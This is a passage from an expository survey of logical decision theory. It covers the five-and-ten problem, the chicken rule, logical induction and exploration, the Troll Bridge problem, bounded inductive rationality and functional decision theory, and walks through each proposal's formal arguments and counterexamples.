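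A reply in the same discussion suggested that the distinction between truth and provability might be "the heart of decision theory". Provability does separate the first two modules. Anyone with the world's code can prove that action 1 yields 1,000. To prove that it also yields 1, they would have to prove that the agent does not take action 1.

*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short, informal post, accepts that some beliefs about oneself are self-fulfilling and proposes that an agent should choose the most useful ones. For example, people who believe they can improve may work at it and become more competent, while those who doubt it may not try. But to choose between two such beliefs, an agent has to compare what would happen if it held each of them, so it needs an action-outcome mapping that treats holding a belief as an action.

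The post's author also argues that counterfactual reasoning makes no sense without uncertainty. A commenter objects that he can know exactly what a chess program will do and still ask what would happen if it made a different move. The author replies that if someone knew every logical consequence of the program's code, supposing a different move would lead to a contradiction, from which anything follows. Both points seem right. The commenter can answer his question because the rules of chess determine the position after every legal move, whichever program is playing. He would need those rules even if he had no idea what the program would do.

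### The chicken rule

In 2011, Nesov found a way to stop an agent from proving that it will not take an action. He summed it up as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The program in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses his idea, which has become known as playing chicken with the universe:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
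2. Otherwise, find a utility for each action that the system proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

Suppose the system proved that the agent does not take a particular action. The first step would make the agent take that action, or another one that the system had also proved it does not take. Either way, the system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, it never proves that the agent does not take a particular action.

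For an agent with a finite search, consistency is enough. If the agent took the action, the system could prove that it did, because it can trace any calculation that ends. That would contradict the earlier proof that the agent does not take the action. The system cannot always trace an agent that consults an oracle. Slepnev originally claimed that consistency was enough for his oracle agent too, but changed the requirement to soundness after a reader corrected him.

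In the five-and-ten problem, the world's code provides an easy proof that taking the $10 yields 10. If the system also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it could prove that the agent does not take the $10, and the chicken rule excludes such a proof. So the agent finds only the correct conditional and takes the $10. The Löb argument now fails at its third step. If P were provable, the agent would also have a proof that it does not take the $10, so it would take the $10 and get 10, which would make P false.

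Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. A commenter on Slepnev's earlier post had argued that this is hardly a handicap, because the decision depends on what the agent discovers about its actions and so should remain unknown while the agent is still finding out.

Benson-Tilsen also proves that his agent must begin each of its lists with an infinite utility, or with the highest possible utility if there is one, to guarantee the best result whatever the actions' true utilities are. If a list begins with anything lower, some set of utilities will make the agent miss the best action. Beginning with an infinite utility works because, if the agent could prove that it does not take some action, it could also "prove" that the action has infinite utility, and would then take it. A sound system cannot prove something false in this way, so the agent finds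 the true utilities. Benson-Tilsen's proof covers only agents that search in a simple, known order with an oracle.

### Limits of the chicken rule

No real computer has a halting oracle, so the programmer has to limit the length of the proofs. Slepnev dislikes such a limit because nothing in the world's code determines what it should be. Even with an oracle, the agent may be unable to prove a utility for some action, and Slepnev's program then fails.

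The rule also commits the agent to doing something terrible if it proves that it won't. For example, if the agent could burn both notes and proves that it won't, it burns them. The rule is safe only if the formal system never proves a falsehood about the agent, so a single mistaken axiom could cause a disaster. Benson-Tilsen doubts that an agent that can edit its own code would necessarily keep the rule.

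The chicken rule also does not guarantee that the conditionals it leaves provable are the right ones. Suppose action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless the formal system proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0. The rule ensures that no such proof exists, so an agent following it would get 10 by taking action 1, but it takes action 2 and gets 5.

To see why, let R be the statement that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. Suppose R is provable and the agent takes action 1. There are two ways this could happen:

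- The first step of the program made it take action 1, because there was a proof that it would not. It therefore gets 0.
- It compared the two actions and preferred action 1, so it must have proved a utility for action 1 other than the 0 in R. The two results together imply that it does not take action 1. So there is a proof that it does not, and it gets 0.

In both cases R is true, so by Löb's theorem R is provable. The agent concludes that action 1 yields 0 and takes action 2. It has found exactly one outcome for each action, so it has no sign that one of them is wrong. The formal system cannot prove its own soundness, so it cannot rule out that the chicken rule will be triggered. As far as the system can prove, the agent takes action 1 only if the rule is triggered.

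The payoff in this example depends on what is provable about the agent as well as on what it does, so one could dismiss the example as unfair in Slepnev's sense. But an agent that relied on the chicken rule could not tell this from the conditionals it had proved.

### Leaving the agent in some doubt

Another way to avoid the trouble is to keep the agent from ever being certain of its action, though Soares and Fallenstein found this remedy unsatisfactory. Some uncertainty is realistic, since no real machine is perfectly reliable. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that meant to take the $5 but occasionally took the $10 by accident would get $10 on those occasions, so its conditional expectation for taking the $10 would be correct.

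Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which this doesn't work. An agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits and made it insane, and its insanity would have many other bad effects. Its conditional expectation for going right is well defined and very low. But that expectation is about going right while insane, which has little to do with whether the right-hand path is good. If the agent always goes left for this reason, something has gone wrong in its reasoning.

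They add that an agent that is only 95 per cent certain of being in a five-and-ten problem can still go through the Löb argument within that 95 per cent. (The Troll Bridge problem, which belongs with learned estimates, is a version of the trap for agents that use probabilities.)

Random errors cause another difficulty when the world contains copies of the agent. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, the agent normally takes both boxes, but it and the predictor's simulation of it each have a small chance of acting at random. If their errors are independent, an agent that takes one box by mistake will probably find it empty, because the simulation is unlikely to have made the same mistake, so taking one box looks like a bad idea. If they always make the same errors, an agent that takes one box gets the million. In the comments on his 2012 post, cousin_it objects that the programmer has to tell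 the agent where its copies are to make them all err together, which Slepnev's and Nesov's agents were supposed to work out for themselves.

### Proof length as a guide to counterfactuals

A spurious proof reasons indirectly, through the agent's own behaviour, so one might expect it to be longer than a natural proof. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested treating a conditional as silly if it is easier to prove its premise false, or its conclusion true, than to prove the conditional directly. Slepnev replied that he could defeat any such test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

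Scott Garrabrant later put forward an informal conjecture along similar lines. Suppose "A implies B" has a short proof, and every proof of "A implies not B" is much longer. Then B is what would really happen if A were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world and an agent for which this gives the wrong answer:

```
def world():
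    if agent() == 1:
        if Peano arithmetic is consistent:
            return 10
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        return 5

def agent():
    if Peano arithmetic proves
       "agent()==1 implies world()==10":
        return 1
    else:
        return 2
```

Mathematicians generally believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 should yield 10. Yet Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 0. To see why, suppose that the agent returns 1 and the world does not return 0. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent, because otherwise the world would have returned 0. The agent's search must have succeeded, so Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 yields 10. Peano arithmetic can verify that this proof exists, so it proves that the agent returns 1. It therefore proves that the world returns 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But by Gödel's theorem,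 a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which contradicts the supposition. So if the agent returns 1, the world returns 0.

Peano arithmetic does not prove that action 1 yields 10, so the agent returns 2 and gets 5. According to the conjecture, if it had returned 1, it would have got nothing and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. It is hard to believe that an agent's choice could affect whether arithmetic is consistent.

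The post traces the error to a step that is "causally backwards". The search's result causes the agent to act, but the proof goes from the action back to the search's success. In the card game, Zack similarly inferred Pete's hand from Pete's decision to play. Such an inference is legitimate when the action is a known fact, but it is the wrong way to work out what would happen if the agent acted differently. In a causal diagram, cutting the arrows into the action prevents this inference, but the post notes that logical reasoning has no good equivalent yet.

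The conjecture still fails if the agent searches only for proofs up to a length limit. Peano arithmetic can then prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10, because running the agent shows that it returns 2, which makes the premise false. That proof has to be longer than the limit, or the agent would have found it and returned 1. The proof that action 1 yields 0 remains short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limit.

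*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a new version of the conjecture that uses proof lengths to define a distance between axioms and statements, but an update reports a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* develops proof-length counterfactuals into a formal method by adapting logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The method gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but it has to replace ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of valuation. The worry about backward reasoning remains, since a short proof can still be the misleading one.

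### Evaluating a substitute agent

Another proposal avoids proofs about the agent's own action. The agent imagines two substitute programs, one that takes the $5 in the present situation and one that takes the $10. Both otherwise behave as the agent does. The agent then proves how much each substitute would receive. Each substitute actually takes its specified action, so neither proof relies on a false premise. The agent finds that the substitutes would receive $5 and $10, so it takes the $10.

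One critic replied that this is basically causal decision theory, because replacing the agent's choice amounts to Pearl's operation of setting an action by hand, and that it might therefore fail on the problems the proof-searching agents were meant to solve. The proposer answered that the aim was only to get extremely simple decisions right, and acknowledged a drawback in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the other player cooperates only if its cooperation is what makes its opponent cooperate. Each substitute's action is fixed, so the other player defects against both, and the agent concludes that it should defect too.

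In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice depends on how the programmer has written the world. If the world takes the agent's program as an input and runs it for both the prediction and the choice, the substitution changes both, and the agent takes one box. If the predictor uses a separate program, such as Nesov's agent2(), the substitution fails in the same way as replacing agent() with a constant, and the agent takes both boxes.

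Benson-Tilsen points out that his agent could also have evaluated different policies correctly by substituting them for its own, but he decided against this because he wanted to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves. Demski and Garrabrant say that someone analysing a decision problem from outside can try out different agents only after dividing the world into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes, which they say is "most of the work". The hole is easy to find in the five-and-ten problem, but in Nesov's problem the agent can find all of it only by proving that agent2() returns the same number as agent(), and it has to reason about its own output again to use that fact.

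## Learning the mapping from past choices

Slepnev's proof-searching agent has no way to evaluate an action when it cannot prove what the action leads to, as when the payoff depends on a distant digit of pi. An agent that has faced many similar choices could use its experience. It would need to assign probabilities to statements it cannot yet prove, including statements about its own output, and correct those probabilities as results come in. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method that most work on this idea uses.

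### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Every sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 0.3. Prices change from day to day while a separate process slowly publishes theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might publish everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most *n* characters.

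Traders are programs that place orders based on the market's prices. Suppose the market keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem is proved, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The most it could have lost is what it spent before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits a market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no trader can exploit if the trader's running time on day *n* is at most some fixed power of *n*.

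Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such a market. Each day, their algorithm looks for prices at which a combined trader, which includes more individual traders over time, neither buys nor sells. A sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" could make that impossible. If a trader bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price, there would be no price at which the trader did neither. Traders therefore have to change their orders gradually as prices change, so that there is always a price between buying and selling at which they do neither.

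The market can therefore price statements about its own prices and about the choices of an agent that uses it. Its prices also come to reflect patterns long before anyone can prove the individual cases. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs eventually add up to about $1, even for inputs on which the program is too slow to run.

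These guarantees are about the long run, so the market would still count as a logical inductor if someone set every price to zero on the 23rd day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and note that it does not make decisions.

### From prices to choices

Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor to make decisions and faces a new copy of the same problem every day. It divides the market price of "the agent takes action *a* and gets utility *u*" by the price of "the agent takes action *a*". The result is the probability of *u* given *a*, which the agent needs to follow evidential decision theory. The agent's probabilities for its own actions are also market prices, so it predicts its choices the same way it predicts everything else.

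The ratios can be absurd at first. In an example from *Logical Induction*, the market on day 17 prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would give A a conditional probability of 1,200 per cent if the definition didn't cap it at 100. The paper also proves that conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence. This theorem doesn't help a decision maker evaluate an action it doesn't take. On a day when the agent takes the $5 note, the sentence "the agent takes the $10" is refutable, so adding it to the axioms makes them inconsistent, and any prices count as a logical inductor for inconsistent axioms.

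### Bets that nobody settles

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that this gap is enough to make the agent fail in the five-and-ten problem. The agent receives whichever note it takes, but there is a logical inductor that leads it to keep taking the $5, even though one would expect it to learn to take the $10.

In this market, one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets. A conditional bet counts only if its condition comes true, and otherwise the bettor gets the stake back. Traders can build one out of ordinary shares. Suppose the market's conditional probability that the agent gets nothing if it takes the $10 is 0.9. To bet on this, a trader buys one share of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" and 0.9 of a share of "the agent does not take the $10". Together they cost 90 cents, however likely the agent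 is to take the $10.

| What happens | The shares pay | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the $10 and gets nothing | $1.00 | gain of $0.10 |
| The agent takes the $10 and gets $10 | $0 | loss of $0.90 |
| The agent takes the $5 | $0.90 | $0 |

The rich trader bets that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays nothing. Its money keeps the estimate for the $10 low, so the agent takes the $5 and the trader gets its stake back. The next day, it makes the same bet with the same money. Other traders can bet that the $10 pays 10, but they get their stakes back too, so they never become rich enough to raise the estimate. The rich trader is always right about the $5, and its claim about the $10 is never tested because the agent never takes the $10.

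The market does learn the theorem "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10", but as a material conditional, which is true whenever the agent leaves the $10. If the price of "the agent takes the $10" falls to a tenth of a cent, the price of this conditional must therefore be at least 99.9 cents. The theorem's price can be this high while the agent's conditional expectation for taking the $10 is zero.

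One reader of Garrabrant's post pointed out that this example could be fixed by requiring the market to give probability 1 to everything already proved and to respect simple logical relations. "The agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" would then have a price of zero, and the conditional expectation would be right. But this works because the payoff is easy to prove, and the reader acknowledged that learned estimates were meant for problems in which the agent cannot prove the payoff.

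Another reader suggested giving new traders enough money before each decision to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. The rich trader would then seem to be taking a risk. The reply was that the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 from time to time, not if the market merely considers this possible. An agent could give each note a probability of one half every morning and still have a baseless estimate of the outcome of taking the one it never takes.

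A rich and malicious trader is a worst case, and most markets may not contain one. Researchers reason about such cases because it is hard to work out precisely how a logical inductor will behave.

### Forced exploration

The usual remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally, whatever its estimates. Suppose a pseudorandom rule makes it take the note with the lower estimate about one day in a hundred, and the market cannot predict which days. Each time the agent takes the $10, the rich trader loses 90 cents on every bet like the one in the table, and the traders who bet against it gain. Eventually the estimate for the $10 rises to 10. The agent then takes the $10 every day except on days when the rule makes it take the $5.

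Garrabrant compares this to the chicken rule, which protects proof-searching agents. Random exploration is risky for an agent that makes many decisions. If one action is catastrophic and has a 1 per cent probability of being tried in each decision, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of taking it at least once within 500 decisions.

Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the exploration rule requires it, and the results may differ. His example adds a predictor to the five-and-ten problem. The agent keeps the note it takes and also receives a much larger reward for being predicted to take the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it knows how often the agent explores but not when. For illustration, suppose the reward is $100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the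 $5.

| The agent's habit | Probability of the $5 | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5, except when exploring | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| Takes the $10, except when exploring | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

While the agent habitually takes the $5, its rare experiments with the $10 bring in $5 more, because the predictor did not predict them. So it learns to prefer the $10. As its habit changes, so does the prediction, and the agent ends up with $11 a day instead of $104. Going back to the $5 looks worse to the agent, since experiments with the $5 now bring in only $6.

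Each of these estimates is correct about exploratory choices. A causal decision theorist would say that the agent has learned the right lesson, because on any day the prediction is fixed and the $10 is worth $5 more. The $109 is misleading for someone who wants to know what follows from deciding to take the $10, because it comes only from days when the agent did not decide.

If the predictor could foresee the exploratory days, an agent that habitually took the $10 would get $105 when it tried the $5 and $10 otherwise, so it would learn to take the $5. What the agent learns about the two notes therefore depends on whether the predictor can predict its random numbers.

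The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts out cooperating, its random defections earn high rewards because the opponent does not expect them. The agent learns to defect more often, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up defecting.

### The Troll Bridge problem

Exploration and the chicken rule both make an agent act for reasons unrelated to the merits of the action. Sam Eisenstat devised a decision problem that penalizes the agent for this, and *Troll Bridge* explains it through a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10.

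For an agent that searches for proofs, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in its logic. Such an agent concludes that crossing would get it blown up, so it wades instead. This choice is understandable, because the agent cannot prove that its logic is consistent and has no way to weigh a small risk.

An agent that assigns probabilities should do better. Suppose it follows a version of the chicken rule: if it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses, and if it gives wading a probability of zero, it wades. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and wades if the two are equal. It also gives a probability of zero to any statement refutable in its logic. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of zero. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

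1. Suppose Q is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of Q. If it gives crossing any probability above zero, its expected utility for crossing is −10, which is worse than 0.
3. So it cannot have crossed because crossing looked better. It must have given crossing a probability of zero.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. This shows that if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.
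6. The agent expects −10 from crossing, and wades.

The agent would have been fine if it had crossed. The argument does not depend on the size of the loss. Even if the explosion reduced utility by only a millionth of a unit, this agent would still wade, because it is certain that crossing leads to the worst outcome. An agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was about 99.99999 per cent sure that the troll would act.

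The agent reasons like the evidential agent that won't pet a cat for fear of learning that the agent itself has a parasite. Crossing would be a sign that something was wrong with its logic. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought this was sane, because an agent that can cross only when its logic has failed had better not cross. The author replied with an example from chess. A player considering an unusual move has to work out what it would do to the position before deciding whether it is a mad move. If he assumes that only a madman would play it, and so that he would play the rest of the game badly, he may reject a good move merely because he was not going to make it.

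Experience does not solve the agent's problem. If it explores at random, the troll counts exploration as another dumb reason and blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. Much the same proof still works. *Troll Bridge* also describes a logical inductor that explores, though it omits the proof for this case. This agent may cross the bridge for a long time, receiving 10 each time and apparently learning that crossing is safe, until it notices the argument above and stops crossing.

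A simple learning program that adjusts its estimates from rewards, without proving anything, is less vulnerable. If it crosses only when exploring, the troll blows up the bridge every time and the program learns to stay away. But if it initially expects crossing to be good, it crosses deliberately, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Whether it fails depends on its initial estimates, whereas the logical agent refuses to cross whatever probabilities it begins with.

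### Separating counterfactual from conditional expectations

The agent at the bridge evaluates crossing by adding "I cross" to what it knows and seeing what follows, as it would with a piece of news. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) proposes that the agent instead keep a separate counterfactual expectation for each action. The only logical constraint would be that this expectation match the actual result when the agent takes the action.

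Demski thinks an agent's counterfactual expectations should agree with its conditional ones in every situation it actually encounters. If they differ, he claims, one can construct a Dutch book against the agent, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But if the agent does not calculate one kind of expectation from the other, the two can still differ in situations it only supposes.

This is enough to stop the proof. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation is 10 for crossing and 0 for wading, and that Q is provable, as in the first step of the argument. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10, so the agent would cross because crossing looked good. The troll would leave the bridge alone and the agent would get 10. It no longer follows that Q is true if it is provable, so Löb's theorem does not apply.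 Without a proof of Q, the conditional expectation can also be 10, and the two expectations never actually differ.

A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crossed because of a counterfactual expectation that differed from its conditional one. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who did not decide as evidential decision theory requires. Since evidential agents do not cross, nobody could cross safely, and refusing would no longer look like a mistake. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which trolls are fair, and defenders of other decision theories could make similar exceptions for their own.

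It is also unclear how the agent would learn its counterfactual expectations. Demski considers a repeated Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, in which the small box holds $1 and the large one holds $10 or nothing. Some traders in the agent's market believe the boxes' contents stay fixed whatever the agent does, while others believe the prediction matches whatever the agent chooses.

| Belief | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
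|---|---|---|
| Contents fixed, agent sure to take both | $0 | $1 |
| Contents fixed, both choices equally likely | $5 | $6 |
| Prediction follows choice, in either case | $10 | $1 |

When the agent is sure to take both boxes, the two groups agree that it will get $1, so the result cannot show which is right. When it is undecided, they disagree about both actions. If it then takes one box and gets $10, the second group was right about that action. The agent's uncertainty about its own choice is useful here because it makes the two groups disagree about something the day's result will test.

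Even so, the second group may not make a profit. Suppose the market also trades in statements about what the agent would have received from the other action, and these bets remain open. After the agent takes one box and finds $10, the first group says that the agent would have got $11 by taking both. Nobody will ever observe this, so if the first group dominates the market, the price can stay near $11 forever, and the second group loses what it bet on $1.

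Conditional bets would prevent this loss, because the bets about taking both boxes would return the traders' stakes. The refund that protected the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem would here protect the traders who predicted the results correctly. Demski would like to use conditional bets, but proofs about untaken actions affect the prices of ordinary ones, which brings back the bridge problem. He suggests treating a conditional bet as a basic contract instead of building it from ordinary shares, so that a proof of "if I cross, the bridge blows up" need not settle its price. This is more radical than Popper's primitive conditional probabilities, which philosophers generally expect to obey the ratio formula wherever it applies. Demski says he has not yet constructed such a system.

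### Generalising from the bets that count

Martín Soto is less worried about untested estimates. Two evidential agents might have to decide together whether to act, partly based on what acting would indicate about a third program's behavior. One agent thinks the third program will help them with probability 0.9 if they act and 0.3 if they do not. The other thinks their action makes little difference. If they act, they may eventually find out whether the 0.9 was reasonable, but nothing will ever test the 0.3. Soto thinks there is no mathematical fact about what the program would have done if they had not acted.

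He argues that the 0.3 can still have support. The agent did not know which of its two estimates it would be able to check against reality, so it used the same rules of thumb for both. Feedback on one estimate therefore corrects the rules that also produced the other. On this view, a belief about how one's action correlates with something else is a generalisation from methods that have worked before. The two agents can settle their disagreement by trying their methods on other questions that do have answers and trusting whichever method does better. More thoroughly, they could combine all their traders in a single logical inductor.

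This is a plausible account of how people justify most of their beliefs about actions they did not take. But it does not solve the problem of the rich trader, which has an excellent record on every settled bet. That record would support its claim about the $10 only if it judged taken and untaken actions by the same method, and we cannot tell from the record whether it does. Soto accepts that a generalisation may be badly wrong in a particular case. He also notes that an agent may have to learn so much to acquire a good method that it finds out which of the alternatives is false, and then has no sensible estimate for it.

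### Testing promises by acting on them

Another response is to stop estimating the value of untaken actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. The theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes.

One reason for this is a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The first option always pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent takes the first option, the second is worth 1, and if it takes the second, it gets 0 when it could have had 0.5. Either way it takes the worse option, so no deterministic agent can both know the value of each option and always take the better one.

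The theory replaces knowledge of the values with a competition between hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also states an estimate of what it will receive. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not too high on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation, and the rewards must have fallen further and further short of the promises in total.

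In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, consider the hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises 0.5. Every test of it yields the promised 0.5, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate must be at least 0.5, and since its estimates are not too high on average, its average reward must also be at least 0.5. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent takes the safe one in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The argument does not use the 1 that the risky option would have paid.

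Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent. In each round, the hypotheses bid for control of the decision. Each bids the reward it promises or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so even one with a bad record can eventually afford another test.

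The five-and-ten problem shows how this auction differs from Garrabrant's market, where a pessimist can prevent the $10 from being tested without losing money. Suppose the $5 counts as a reward of 0.5 and the $10 as 1, and the hypothesis "take the $5 and get 0.5" has been winning every round. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" saves its allowance until it has 0.51, bids that amount, wins and receives 1. From the next round on, it can bid the full reward of 1 that it promises, and it always receives that reward when it wins. A rich hypothesis that predicted the $10 was worthless could not prevent this, because low bids do not lower anyone else's.

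The agent's choices must be unpredictable to its own hypotheses. A hypothesis that could predict the agent's next choice could recommend a different option every time and predict a reward of 1 for it. Its prediction would keep exceeding the agent's estimate, but the agent would never test it. Oesterheld and colleagues use this argument to prove that the agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it considers.

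In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the agent learns to take one box because it receives the promised million whenever it follows the hypothesis that recommends doing so. More generally, if some option yields at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, the agent will come to receive at least that amount on average. This guarantee is weaker when the predictor cannot foresee individual choices. In the example with the $100 reward, taking the $10 yields at least $10 whatever the predictor expects, while taking the $5 is guaranteed to yield only $5. The theorem therefore guarantees the agent $10 a day, although it could have received more than $100.

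The tests are a kind of exploration and carry a similar danger. If a hypothesis predicts a high reward for a catastrophic action, the agent will eventually test it by taking that action. The theory assumes that there is always another round and that the agent cares only about the reward in the current one.

Much research on learning from repeated choices judges an agent by its regret, the difference between the reward it received and the reward the best option would have given. To keep regret low in problems like the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent has to choose at random in a way its environment cannot predict. Oesterheld and colleagues do not want to require this, and they give a version of Newcomb's problem in which low regret is the wrong aim. The agent has two options and takes the first with probability *p*. The first option gives a reward of 1/4 + *p*/2, and the second always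 gives *p*/4 more.

| | First option pays | Second option pays | Agent receives | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first (*p* = 1) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always takes the second (*p* = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that minimises its regret takes the second option and receives a third of what it could have had. It has nothing to regret only because its own policy has also made the first option worthless. A committed causal decision theorist might accept this result, since the second option never yields less than the first.

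When two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round, but they are not guaranteed to. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could secure on their own, some pair of these agents settles arbitrarily close to it. So some pairs cooperate in almost every round, while others almost always defect.

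## Supposing that the decision procedure returns a different output

Oesterheld and colleagues' learning agents never estimate what reward an action they didn't take would have brought. An agent that follows a logical decision theory needs such estimates. To get them, it supposes that its decision procedure returns a certain action, works out what the world would then be like, and repeats this for every other action. All but one of these suppositions are false, and an agent that knows how it makes choices can draw a disastrous conclusion from them.

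### Drescher's problem

The computer scientist Gary Drescher pointed out the difficulty, and Wei Dai discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009. An agent chooses among numbered actions, each worth its own number, so action 6 is worth 6 and action 7 is worth 7. The agent knows these values and knows that it maximises utility. When it considers action 6, it reasons: "Suppose I choose action 6. I never choose an action worse than another. Action 7 is worth 7, so action 6 must be worth at least 7."

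The same reasoning applies to every action on the list, so in the resulting mapping every action is worth at least as much as the best one. The agent then has no reason to prefer action 7 to action 1. It also knows that action 6 is worth 6, which contradicts what it has inferred, and from a contradiction it could derive any value.

The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong by proving which note it would take. Drescher's agent can go wrong without knowing which action it will take, because it knows that it chooses well. Bonanno avoided this problem by assuming that Bob does not know that he chooses well.

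The inference is sometimes correct. Yudkowsky imagined that the agent forgets its decision and a trustworthy witness tells it that it picked action 6. The agent should then conclude that it had calculated a higher expected utility for action 6 than for action 7. But a careful pedestrian who is still deciding whether to cross a road should not suppose that she crosses, infer that the road must be safe, and step out.

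### Two repairs from 2009

Dai answered that his agent does not make the inference. Here the world program calls the agent's procedure and pays out the number it returns. To evaluate action 6, the agent replaces the call with "return 6" and runs the program, which pays 6. The agent never considers why the procedure would have returned 6.

Dai later added that the agent should sometimes consider why it would choose an action. For example, a second, very similar agent may be about to face the same decision. To predict what the second agent will do if the first picks action 6, the first can assume that action 6 looked best to both of them. It can use this assumption only to predict events, then evaluate those events with its own utility function, which the assumption doesn't change.

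Another participant similarly proposed that an agent can simulate a version of itself that thinks action 6 is best without agreeing, just as someone can simulate a sheet of paper with "1 + 1 = 3" written on it without believing the sum. Yudkowsky replied that this still requires a precise rule about which conclusions the agent may draw from the simulation. The rule has to let the agent conclude that the box is full in Newcomb's problem, but not that action 6 is worth at least 7 in Drescher's problem.

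Yudkowsky's own solution uses Pearl's causal diagrams, with an extra node for the output of the agent's computation. Arrows lead into this node from the agent's reasons, such as the values of the actions, and out of it to the agent's movements and anything else that depends on the same computation, such as a prediction. To evaluate action 6, the agent cuts the incoming arrows, sets the node to 6 and follows the outgoing arrows. Because the incoming arrows are cut, supposing that the output is 6 gives the agent no information about how good action 6 is.

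He admitted that he could not explain how the agent would draw the diagram, but he doubted that the agent could instead run the rest of the universe as a program. The agent's computer exerts a gravitational pull on its surroundings, and that pull depends on the states of transistors that the agent has not yet calculated. Substitution also fails in Nesov's example, where the predictor runs a different program.

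### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turned this surgery into a general rule. The agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Let *A* be the agent's physical action and *F* the output of its decision function, given its beliefs and observations. With Pearl's notation do(…) for setting a node by hand, a causal decision theorist chooses the *a* that maximises

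E[*U* | do(*A* = *a*)]

and a functional decision theorist chooses the *a* that maximises

E[*U* | do(*F* = *a*)]

The agent's beliefs include the variable *F*, which is a fact about what the agent does with those beliefs. This circularity is harmless because the agent needs only to name the output, not to know its value.

Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators on opposite sides of the globe to explain what changes under this supposition. Both calculators work out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336 because they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two such systems "subjunctively depend" on that function. If a scribe in Paris copies down what one calculator shows, her note depends on the function too. But if both calculators happen to be pink, supposing that the first were green implies nothing about the second.

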